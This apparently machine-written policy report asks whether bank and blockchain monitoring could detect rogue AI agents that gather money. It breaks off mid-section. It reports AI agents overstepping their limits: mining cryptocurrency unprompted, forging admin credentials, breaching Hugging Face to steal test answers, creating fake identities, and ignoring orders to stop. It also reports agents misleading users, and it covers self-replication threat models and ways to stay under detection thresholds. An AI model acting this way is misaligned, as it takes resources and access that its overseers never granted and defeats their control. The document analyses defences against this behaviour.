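# Financial monitoring as an early warning of rogue AI activity

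## How financial monitoring works and what it would have to detect

Financial monitoring is the screening of payments and customers for signs of crime. Banks, payment firms and crypto exchanges do most of it, largely because the law requires it. They report suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that analyses these reports. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The system developed in response to money laundering, fraud and the financing of terrorism.

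Some AI researchers worry that rogue AI agents could use financial accounts. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions, including payments, with little step-by-step human direction. A rogue AI is an AI system pursuing goals that its developer or operator has not authorised and does not control. Such a system would probably need money to buy computing power, and most money moves through firms that keep records. Existing financial monitoring might therefore detect an AI system building up funds outside human control, though perhaps not soon enough to matter. No confirmed case is publicly known, so the evidence is indirect and starts with how financial monitoring handles unusual payments by ordinary customers.

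### From a payment to an investigator

Suppose a small design company's bank account normally receives a few hundred dollars at a time. One day $9,000 arrives from a payer the company has never dealt with, and within an hour most of it goes to a firm that rents servers.

Whether anyone notices the design company's payment depends first on transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners (the FFIEC is the joint council of US banking regulators), describes a range of systems. The simplest list every transfer above a set amount. More elaborate ones combine several rules, or compare an account with its own past and with similar customers. The payment is unlike the company's past ones, so one of the more elaborate systems would probably produce an alert.

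An analyst reviewing an alert looks for an innocent explanation, such as a house sale, inheritance or gift. The analyst searches public sources and the customer's file, which holds the results of the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks on identity and background. The analyst then recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities, and a designated person or committee decides. The FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". A bank does not have to record why it decided against filing, according to answers that the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025) published jointly with other agencies, so if an alert is closed in error, there may be no written reasoning to learn from.

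*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), sets the legal test. A bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone has arranged the payments to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. It may also report smaller sums.

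If the analyst concludes on 24 March that the payment is suspicious, the bank has 30 calendar days, until 23 April, to file a report. If it has no suspect, it may take at most another 30 days, until 23 May. The three weeks between the alert and the conclusion do not count, because under FFIEC guidance the filing period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it. The guidance sets no fixed limit for the review, only a "reasonable period of time". In an emergency, such as laundering still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. If the activity continues, the bank reviews the next 90 days and files again. On NCUA's timeline, the first report is filed on day 30 and the follow-up on day 150.

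Once the bank files the report with FinCEN, police and prosecutors can search for it. It is their job to establish whether a crime took place, since the bank does not have to investigate or confirm one. The reporting rule sets no deadline for anyone to read the report. Filing does not freeze the account. The bank decides whether to keep the customer, and the police may ask it in writing to leave the account open.

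Investigators who already have a suspect's name from another source can also ask banks what they hold under it. This retrospective tracing is much easier than proactive flagging, which means finding the suspect from transactions alone. Only proactive flagging would warn of a rogue AI that nobody yet suspects.

### Who can see what

Each firm along the way holds a different part of the picture.

| | Can see | Generally cannot see |
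|---|---|---|
| Bank | The named customer, the balance, every payment in and out of its own accounts, login data | The customer's accounts elsewhere; where money goes after it reaches the next bank |
| Card processor | Card number, merchant, amount, time, often some data on the device | The buyer's income and balance; usually the items bought |
| Crypto exchange | The verified customer, trades, deposits and withdrawals with their blockchain addresses | Who controls the outside addresses that send or receive the coins |
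| Blockchain-analytics firm | Every transfer on a public blockchain, plus its own labels for known addresses | Legal names, unless another source supplies them; trades inside an exchange; bank payments |
| FIU | Reports from many firms, which it can compare | Most of the payments that no firm reported |

None of them reliably records whether a human chose to make a payment. A bank may notice that logins look automated, but many businesses automate their payments. KYC checks identify a person, or the people behind a company, but don't establish whether a human chooses each payment.

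The US government has recently begun collecting less information on companies. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to it and announced that it would delete the information it held on them, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026). Banks still have to make their own checks, but the requirements may change. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reported that a new FinCEN rule on identifying clients' true owners was on its way. FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old proposal to require identifying details with smaller cross-border payments and with crypto transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

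*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes 2013 FinCEN guidance that treats exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Money transmitters have their own duty to report suspicious transactions, under the eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. Someone who pays directly from their own crypto wallet has no such duty, and there may be no firm in between that does.

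### Following money on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read. It shows the amount, time and addresses for each transaction. An address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key, with no name attached, and whoever holds the matching private key can spend the funds. To trace money, an analyst has to work out which addresses are controlled by the same party and then link one of them to a name.

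On Bitcoin, analysts group addresses mainly by looking for payments that draw on coins at several addresses at once. Each address needs a signature from its own key, so they infer that a single party holds all the keys. They also add addresses that appear to receive a payer's change. If someone spends a coin worth 10 to pay a bill of 7, the remaining 3, less a fee, usually goes to a new address belonging to the payer. Both inferences can fail, since several people can sign one payment jointly and mixing services are designed to obscure these links. On chains such as Ethereum, where an address works more like a standing account, analysts rely more on who first funded an address, on timing, and on repeated deposits to the same place.

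Investigators usually learn who is behind a group of addresses at the point where crypto meets the ordinary economy. If one address in the group sends coins to an exchange, the exchange knows which customer it credited, and investigators with legal authority can ask for the name. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) write that most of the available control lies at these exchange points. They add that issuers of stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency, can freeze funds, but warn that exchanges with lax identity checks weaken the whole arrangement.

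Even when tracing works, it shows that several wallets have the same controller but not whether that controller is a person or a program, because both sign with a key in the same way. Marino and Juels expect that it may be hard to tell harmful activity by AI agents from that of people. Machine learning may not help much yet. Allen and colleagues find that AI-based detection on blockchains works best in controlled settings with ample training data, and there are almost no confirmed rogue-AI wallets to train on.

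### How a rogue AI might get and spend money

Money is useful for almost any goal, so researchers expect a misaligned system to seek it whatever its other goals. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (12 November 2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a scenario in which agents raise revenue, buy computing power and spread. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence more formally. Its agent follows a goal that its developer gave it, so it need not start out rogue, but the economics would be the same for one that did.

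An agent can pay its own way once its expected revenue over some period covers its costs:

E(R) ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here, inference means running the AI model, and retries are the waste from failed attempts. At this stage the agent has money but still runs on a particular server or account, so anyone who shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has. In the next stage, the agent removes this weakness by renting more machines and starting copies of itself on them. The population persists if new copies start faster than defenders can shut them down. An analyst would see copies that share a wallet as one group, but copies with separate wallets might have nothing in common on the ledger except their initial funding.

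A rogue agent's income and spending can be small. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about one dollar an hour, or $168 a week, for running one agent system under certain configurations. They also cite a report of a different agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. Because the figures come from different systems, they indicate only the order of magnitude. At a dollar an hour, an agent would take about seven months to spend $5,000, the threshold at which a US bank must report suspicious transactions. A thousand copies would spend $24,000 a day, but a bank would see that total only if the money ran through its own accounts and it could connect those accounts. A frontier-scale model on rented hardware would cost far more to run, so it would be easier to notice.

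AI agents looked weak at earning money in 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, one leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, though newer models may well have passed that figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. The test environments were simplified, and the institute cautions that even a perfect score would not mean a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. At the time, the institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

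*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own servers with bitcoin and multiply from one node that a human starts. The tests ran the unmodified code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market. They are evidence that the purchasing loop can work, but they reveal very little about whether real sellers or monitors would have interrupted it.

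Even people who take the scenario seriously disagree about whether such a population could reach a dangerous size. Those who doubt it argue that growth would expose the population, since more copies mean more purchases and more complaints. Advanced chips are also expensive, and a rogue system would be bidding against companies with far more money. On the other side, chips are widely held, some sellers ask few questions, and a population split into small independent groups might be as hard to clear out as a criminal network. Qu and colleagues argue along these lines that central control would reduce the number of such agents without eliminating them. That argument supports survival more than scale, and both views could be partly right, since rogue agents could be very hard to remove completely and still hold only a tiny share of the world's computing power. The disagreement seems to depend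 mainly on whether buying computing power remains a chokepoint, which matters more to a monitor than how the agents got their money.

### Three test cases

What a bank sees, however, depends on how the money came in. If a rogue AI funds itself by fraud or theft, victims complain, money arrives from strangers and leaves quickly, and the bank's ordinary fraud rules apply. The bank might well report the account and close it, which would cut off some of the AI's funds, but nobody would learn that a rogue AI was running it.

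In the earned-money case, the AI does lawful work, such as freelance programming, and takes payment through an account in the name of a person or a company. The records are in most respects those of a small business. The difference is AI-controlled accumulation, a build-up of money or assets whose use an AI system in fact decides, and no field in a payment message records that. Whether a bank would have any duty to report it is a separate legal question.

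In the authorised-account case, a company gives an AI agent a real account, perhaps to buy cloud services, and the agent later starts using it for purposes the company did not authorise. The company is honest and gave truthful information in its identity checks, so monitoring would have to detect the misuse from the account's activity. It would have to distinguish that misuse from agent commerce, the legitimate buying and selling that AI agents do for people and firms.

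### What would count as early warning

Monitoring can give early warning of a rogue AI only if its activity leaves a record, the record differs from that of legitimate activity, the flags are few enough for people to check, and someone can act in time.

The easiest requirement to meet is that transactions leave a record. Bank payments and public blockchain transfers both do, but different parties hold the records. The test cases differ in how suspicious the activity looks. Stolen money usually looks suspicious, earned money may not, and an authorised account looks suspicious only to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. The number of flags depends on how rare rogue AIs are among all the accounts that look like theirs. If they are very rare, even a good test will mostly flag innocent accounts.

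A warning is early enough if it arrives while the agent still depends on one server, because a single shutdown would then end it. If the design company's account belonged to an agent whose copies doubled every ten days (an invented rate), the population would have grown more than thirtyfold between the alert on 3 March and the filing deadline of 23 April. By 23 May, the deadline if the bank has no suspect, it would be over 270 times its original size. The duty to telephone could shorten the delay a great deal, but only if the bank recognised that it was dealing with an emergency.

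The warning also has to reach someone who can stop the agent, and the secrecy of SARs can prevent this. Under the eCFR text, a bank may disclose a report to FinCEN, law enforcement and its regulators. It may not tell an AI developer, a server company or anyone involved in the transaction that the report exists, although the rule leaves more room for sharing the underlying facts. In the authorised-account case, the people involved include the operator, who is innocent and could switch the agent off. The bank can still ring the operator to ask about an odd payment, as fraud teams routinely do, and that call might achieve more than the report.

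## Recorded cases of AI systems seeking resources

The clearest published case of an AI system taking resources it had not been given is that of ROME, a programming agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that during training ROME used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work in return for coins. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks did not require it.

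The first sign was a burst of alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall early one morning. Some were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its logs of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these steps itself. In one episode, it also opened a remote-access link from a cloud machine to an outside address.

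The reason for the mining is less clear. ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The team calls the mining an instrumental side effect of this process but does not explain how mining would have raised the reward.

Nobody seems to have traced any money. The team did not report a coin, wallet or payment, or how much processor time was lost. Mining software normally needs an address for its earnings, so there may have been one, but without it an outsider cannot tell whether ROME earned anything. The agent bought nothing, so a bank would have had nothing to detect. If someone had later sold the coins on a crypto exchange, they would have looked like any small miner's. The cost fell on the team's computing budget, so cloud and billing records would have been a better place to look.

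The people running the servers first mistook the activity for an ordinary fault or break-in. A cryptocurrency exchange would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have known much less and criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers.

### Inside the AI companies

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR looked for behaviour like ROME's at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or went beyond what users had allowed, in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR's examples of such overreach include acquiring or using resources an agent was not meant to have. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term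 power.

That distinction matters for financial monitoring because an agent that is only trying to finish its current task has little reason to save money and will often take what it needs directly. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by a careers non-profit, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had instructions to use an older AI model through an account that the testers supplied, but the account had run out of credits. Opus noted that the scoring covered only its outputs, searched online for a free model and used that instead, so it obtained the resource without any payment.

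80,000 Hours argues that limits of this kind are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. METR uses that term for a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Extra computing power helps a model complete its task, and training rewards completion. METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Such a deployment would run on the company's own machines, so a bank would again see no sign of it.

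METR's negative finding on AI systems seeking long-term power is somewhat credible because the companies told it about unpublished incidents. But the finding is limited to what the companies had noticed. It also describes early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, also says the agents were stealing test solutions.

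Along the way, the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test run, another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that the agent behind the breach used credentials that were already public to enter four accounts at four other services. Such access can be worth money because it may allow the use of computers that someone else pays for. If any of the four accounts charged for use, its owner might have found an unfamiliar charge on a bill some weeks later.

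Security staff uncovered the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company detected unexpected behaviour by its models and investigated. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack only when it asked for the credentials involved to be revoked and was told they already had been. Axios reports that OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier, so even a company with full access to the logs did not act on them in time to prevent the breach.

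Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real production systems, according to a newsletter from Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI oversight tools. The newsletter also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) identified 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in July tests. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to win over a reviewer. The attempt failed, and AISI caught it because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security policy institute IST, identifies the agent as a Claude model.

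The fake identities are the detail most relevant to banks, because know-your-customer checks exist partly to catch them. But this agent was trying to persuade a programmer, which didn't require passing a financial firm's checks.

The goals reported at OpenAI and AISI were test answers and a reviewer's approval, neither of which involved money, credits or purchases. Money may still have moved, since investigators were mainly asking which systems the agents had entered and could easily have omitted a small charge to someone's account.

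### Incidents that users reported

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects online posts by people who use AI agents outside laboratories. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) began with 3.39 million posts on X that mentioned AI alongside signs of trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model cut these to 183,420, and a stronger model scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or concealed what it was doing. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least 5. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility, and only one scored 8.

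A few of these incidents come close to involving payments. One coding agent, asked to make a demonstration account, gave the account a paid subscription by writing the record directly into the app's database. A payment firm cannot see a subscription that nobody paid for, but the app's owner could find it by comparing subscriptions with receipts. Another agent, asked to fetch a verification code, signed up for an email service with its user's address and began to obtain an access key for itself, despite repeated orders to stop. A payment firm would have had a record of this only if the service charged a fee.

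An agent lost the largest sum that the researchers mention. It was in charge of a crypto project's treasury and sent about $270,000 worth of tokens, 5.2% of the total supply, to a user who had asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth a tiny fraction of that. The token's price fell by 60%. Anyone watching the ledger could have seen the transfer, but the agent was losing money because the user had manipulated it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the agent's failure to understand the situation may explain the transfer better than any hidden goal.

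The researchers suggest that signs of market manipulation might expose agents building up funds for covert tasks. They did not test this idea, which would require market data rather than posts on X.

The Observatory's monthly incident count rose from 65 to 319 over the study period, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory has counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 so far, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the July count at over 300, nearly double June's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the increase in their study could reflect wider use of agents or changed reporting habits as well as changed behaviour. The totals also include every kind of misbehaviour, mostly involving code and files, so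 they do not show whether resource-seeking has increased.

### Tests of obtaining money and identity

Tests can measure abilities that agents in the recorded incidents did not need. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks that test what a model would need to copy itself across the internet, and some of them concern obtaining resources. One task is to sign up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another is to set up a bitcoin wallet and send a transaction, and a third is to pass a simple KYC check with a fabricated photograph and identity document.

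AISI tested seven leading models in a closed environment, replacing outside services with simulations where it could. The best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check completely.

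AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers in traditional finance without human helpers. It expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the tests. Its later self-replication scores, which had reached 60% by 2025, combine many tasks, so they do not measure how well models now do on the identity check alone. The test's identity check was simple and may be easier to pass than a bank's.

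The check would matter less in the earned-money and authorised-account cases, because a human has already passed it. Earning the money may be the harder part. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Newer models may do better, but a bank monitoring an account like that would have seen at most some spending and no income, which is common among new businesses.

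### How the cases came to light

| Case | What the system took or sought | First signal | What a financial firm could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Processor time for mining | Cloud firewall alerts | Coins reaching an exchange, if there were any |
| Opus 4.6 without credits | A free AI model | Record of the test | Nothing |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Test answers and credentials | Security investigations | A charge, if any of the accounts billed for use |
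| Anthropic's three incidents | Access to production systems | Review of past test runs | No known payment |
| AISI's test agent | Approval for malicious code | Network-security monitoring | No known payment |
| Self-granted subscription | A paid software plan | A post on X | Nothing; the app's owner could notice a missing payment |
| Treasury agent | Nothing; it gave tokens away | Posts on X, alongside a public ledger | The transfer itself |

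No financial firm supplied the first signal in any of these cases, but that doesn't show that financial monitoring would miss a rogue AI, because the people who found the cases were mostly watching computers. Developers and testers read logs, and programmers posted what they saw on their own screens. As Eastern Eye notes, someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and report it publicly before the Observatory can count it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect substantial under-reporting, partly because companies keep their transcripts confidential. If an agent quietly earned money through an account and nobody read its logs, it would be missing from all of these sources.

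Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 AI agents misuse resources on machines whose owners keep logs, and 10 others accumulate money in bank accounts. If the people reading the logs catch half of the first group, the public record will contain 50 cases, none found by a bank. The record would be the same whether banks had stopped all 10 of the others or none, because banks' reports are secret and would probably not mention an AI.

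The cases also provide no evidence that monitoring would work. Estimating how often it catches a rogue AI would require cases in which an AI gathered money through a firm that screens payments, and none of these cases meets that description. Only the treasury agent clearly moved money, and it was giving the money away.

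## The arithmetic of finding a rare rogue AI among many legitimate agents

Even without confirmed cases, we can use probability theory to calculate how accurate a test would have to be to find a rogue AI. The required accuracy depends heavily on how rare rogue AIs are among the agents that look like them.

### From accuracy to precision

As an invented example, suppose that AI agents run a million accounts and that ten are rogue. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are rogue, is 1 in 100,000. A monitoring system screens every account and flags 90% of the rogue ones (its sensitivity) and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate).

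On average the system flags 9 of the 10 rogue accounts, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 9 in about 10,009, or 0.09%.

If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both rogue and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate but flagged by mistake. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, false flags would have to fall from 10,000 to 9, which requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even catching every rogue account would add only one true flag.

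The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × s/f

The ratio s/f, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the system flags a rogue account than a legitimate one. Here it is 90. The odds that an account is rogue are 1 to 99,999 before a flag and about 1 to 1,111 after it. The flag makes the account about 90 times as likely to be rogue, but the chance is still less than 0.1%.

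People easily mistake accuracy for precision, the chance that a report is right. Time's *How to catch terrorists (and lots and lots of non-terrorists)* poses a similar problem as a multiple-choice question. In it, software listens to every American phone line and recognises terrorists with 99% accuracy, and one person in 100,000 is a terrorist. The options for the software's precision range from 99% to one in 1,000, and the lowest is correct.

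The likelihood ratio would differ between the three test cases. If an AI steals money, complaints from victims could make the ratio high, although most of the flagged accounts would belong to human criminals. An AI that earns money by ordinary freelance programming may set off alerts about as often as legitimate agents in the same trade. The ratio would then be close to 1, so a flag would barely change the probability that an account belongs to a rogue AI.

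### Adding more tests

One remedy is to run a second test on the flagged accounts. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, so a legitimate account that fails one test is no more likely than any other legitimate account to fail the next. About 8 rogue accounts and 100 legitimate ones would remain, a precision of 7.5%. A third such test would leave about 7 rogue accounts and 1 legitimate one, a precision of 88%. Each test multiplies the odds that a flagged account is rogue by 90 but misses a tenth of the remaining rogue accounts, so the three tests together miss nearly 3 of the original 10. Testing in stages also lets the bank reserve expensive checks, such as phoning the operator, for the last hundred or so accounts.

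The table shows how these results change with the base rate.

| Rogue accounts per million | Precision after one test | After two independent tests | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.8% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 7.5% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Counting agent wallets on public blockchains can help estimate the total number of agents, but not how many are rogue. If agent commerce grew tenfold while the number of rogue accounts stayed the same, precision after one test would fall about tenfold, even though the test was just as accurate. Registering legitimate agents could raise precision by leaving fewer of them in the group to search.

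The larger problem is that the tests are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they look for accounts that are active around the clock, spend most of their income on computing and often pay new suppliers. A legitimate company that runs automated research on rented servers might fail all three for the same reason. Say that 2,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to companies like this, and that each test flags 90% of them, the same rate as for rogue accounts. Each test could still have an overall false-positive rate of 1%, so measuring the tests separately wouldn't reveal the problem. But after all three, about 1,460 of these lookalikes would remain alongside 7 rogue accounts. The precision would be 0.5%, not the 88% expected from independent tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would remove rogue accounts and lookalikes at the same rate. The bank would need a test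 on which the two groups differ, such as whether the operator knows what the agent is buying.

Errors also tend to repeat over time. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned in 2003 that monthly screening of everyone in the United States could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year, even at 99.9% accuracy. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, object that the figure treats each month's errors as largely independent, when a test would often flag the same people again. They estimate the assumption could inflate the total as much as tenfold. Repeated errors would save a bank some work, since its analysts could recognise accounts they had already cleared. But in the authorised-account case, the agent behaves properly at first, so an old clearance may be out of date.

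More data can make a rogue AI harder to find if analysts don't know what one looks like and search for anything unusual. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that the more characteristics a search combines, the more likely an ordinary person is to look unusual. If a search covers 20 unrelated characteristics, each unusual in 1% of accounts, 18% of accounts would be unusual in at least one way.

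### The dispute over data mining for terrorists

American researchers argued about the same arithmetic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government was considering searching personal records for signs of terrorist plots. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) compared this with testing everyone for a rare disease. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and the test is 99% accurate, screening 300 million people finds 297,000 patients but sends nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. Terrorists are far rarer, but an equally accurate search of the whole US population for the 19 hijackers would still have produced about 3 million suspects.

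Gerson (2010), in *Superfreakonomics om terrorism*, quotes a banking version of this calculation from Levitt and Dubner's popular economics book *SuperFreakonomics*. In this example, a bank's algorithm is 99% accurate and the United Kingdom has 500 terrorists among about 50 million adults. The algorithm finds 495 of them and wrongly identifies 500,000 other people. The base rate is 1 in 100,000, as in the example of the million accounts, and the precision is almost the same, at 0.1%.

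Jonas and Harper's other main argument was that terrorism offered no patterns to learn from. Models of card fraud draw on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years and differed from one another. Without a known pattern, investigators might look for anomalies, but terrorists could defeat such a search by behaving as normally as possible. The argument applies even more strongly to rogue AI, because there are no confirmed financial cases. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, adds that card companies can tolerate false alarms because each requires only a phone call.

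Jonas and Harper also describe an attempt to find terrorists in this way. Shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with traits he thought suggested links to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper emphasise that over 99% of the names were wrong, but investigators could have checked 1,200 people, and finding five hijackers before the attacks would have been well worth it. Their other objection seems stronger. Asher made the list after the attacks, when everyone knew who the attackers were and how they had worked, so it can't show that he would have found them beforehand. Anyone who designs warning signs around the first known rogue AI will face the same problem.

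Taipale (2007) replied to Jonas and Harper in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepted that one test would produce mostly false positives. In his example, a 99.9% accurate test finds 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists but also flags about 300,000 innocent people. But he objected that nobody should build a system that relies on one test of one database. He said real systems work in stages and collect more data only on the people who remain after each stage. He also argued that investigators could learn from the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft and the use of front businesses.

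Taipale judged a test by its "lift", meaning how much more common true cases are among the people it selects than in the whole population. The system that screened a million accounts has a lift of about 90, so it would help an analyst choose which accounts to check first. Staged testing, however, depends on the stages making errors that are at least partly independent. Taipale's point about preceding activities helps most when the money is stolen, because if an AI earns its money lawfully, most of what it does beforehand may be lawful too.

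The National Research Council, which advises the US government, took a position between the two. It concluded that automated identification of terrorists was not feasible, because unusual patterns would usually be innocent and would produce more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could follow. It thought pattern searches could still help people decide where to direct their efforts. But it expected very little benefit when investigators had neither past cases to learn from nor a suspect to start from, which is the situation of a bank looking for rogue AIs today.

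Little public evidence was available to settle the dispute. Harper (2007), in written answers for *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told senators that secrecy made it difficult to judge whether the government's programmes worked. Even with full access, sensitivity would be hard to measure, because someone would have to look for the cases the system missed. In the million-account example, the system clears one rogue account along with nearly 990,000 legitimate ones. Checking 10,000 of the cleared accounts at random would give about a 1% chance of finding it.

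### Links and groups

Both sides agreed that following links from a known suspect is useful. Jonas and Harper note that the authorities already suspected two of the hijackers and knew they were in the United States. Many of the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, so a search that began with those two could have led to others.

A link to a known rogue AI raises the odds that an account is rogue before the system tests it. Suppose a cloud company finds the address of a rogue AI's wallet in its logs, and 1 in 50 of the accounts that have dealt with that wallet is also rogue. The starting odds for these accounts are 1 to 49, so a flag from the original system would be right about 65% of the time, even though the system's error rates haven't changed.

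Taipale points out that following links is hard to separate from screening everyone. Two travellers who share a frequent-flyer number may be innocent, but a traveller who shares one with a suspected terrorist is worth investigating. Finding that connection may require searching everybody's frequent-flyer numbers. Similarly, a bank might have to search all its customers' payments to find the few accounts linked to a rogue AI's wallet.

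Links between people may help even without a known suspect. Jensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of five people, about 2% of which were terrorist cells. A first test scored each person, and terrorists averaged 1.5 standard deviations higher than others. A second pass replaced each person's score with the average for that person and everyone linked to them. The second pass did better at every threshold, even though half of the links led outside the group.

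Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If all the links stayed within a group of five and the errors were independent, the gap between terrorists and others would grow from 1.5 to about 3.4 standard deviations. In another version, the researchers followed links only from the 2% of people with the highest scores. This was less accurate, but the system needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

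The simulation's base rate was about 2,000 times that of the million-account example, so its success doesn't show that flags would be precise when rogue AIs are very rare. Jensen and colleagues also note that the method hardly helps against someone who acts alone, and that people who know about it can avoid creating links. A test might also make the same mistake about everyone in an innocent group. If a company ran fifty identical agents, for example, one odd but harmless habit could make all fifty look suspicious, and averaging would only strengthen the false impression.

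It also matters whether the ten rogue accounts belong to ten AIs or to one. If one AI controls all ten, they are Sybil accounts, which look independent but have a single controller. A monitor then needs to catch only one of them, provided it can trace the rest, so it can afford a much stricter test. Suppose the stricter test catches only 20% of rogue accounts but flags just 1 legitimate account in 10,000. It would produce about 100 false flags instead of 10,000, and the chance of catching at least one of the ten would be:

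1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

This again assumes independence. If the ten accounts behave identically, the test will tend to catch all of them or none, and the chance could fall to about 20%. Counting groups also doesn't automatically make rogue AIs less rare. If every legitimate operator also had ten accounts, rogue controllers would still be only 1 in 100,000.

### When a false alarm is worth checking

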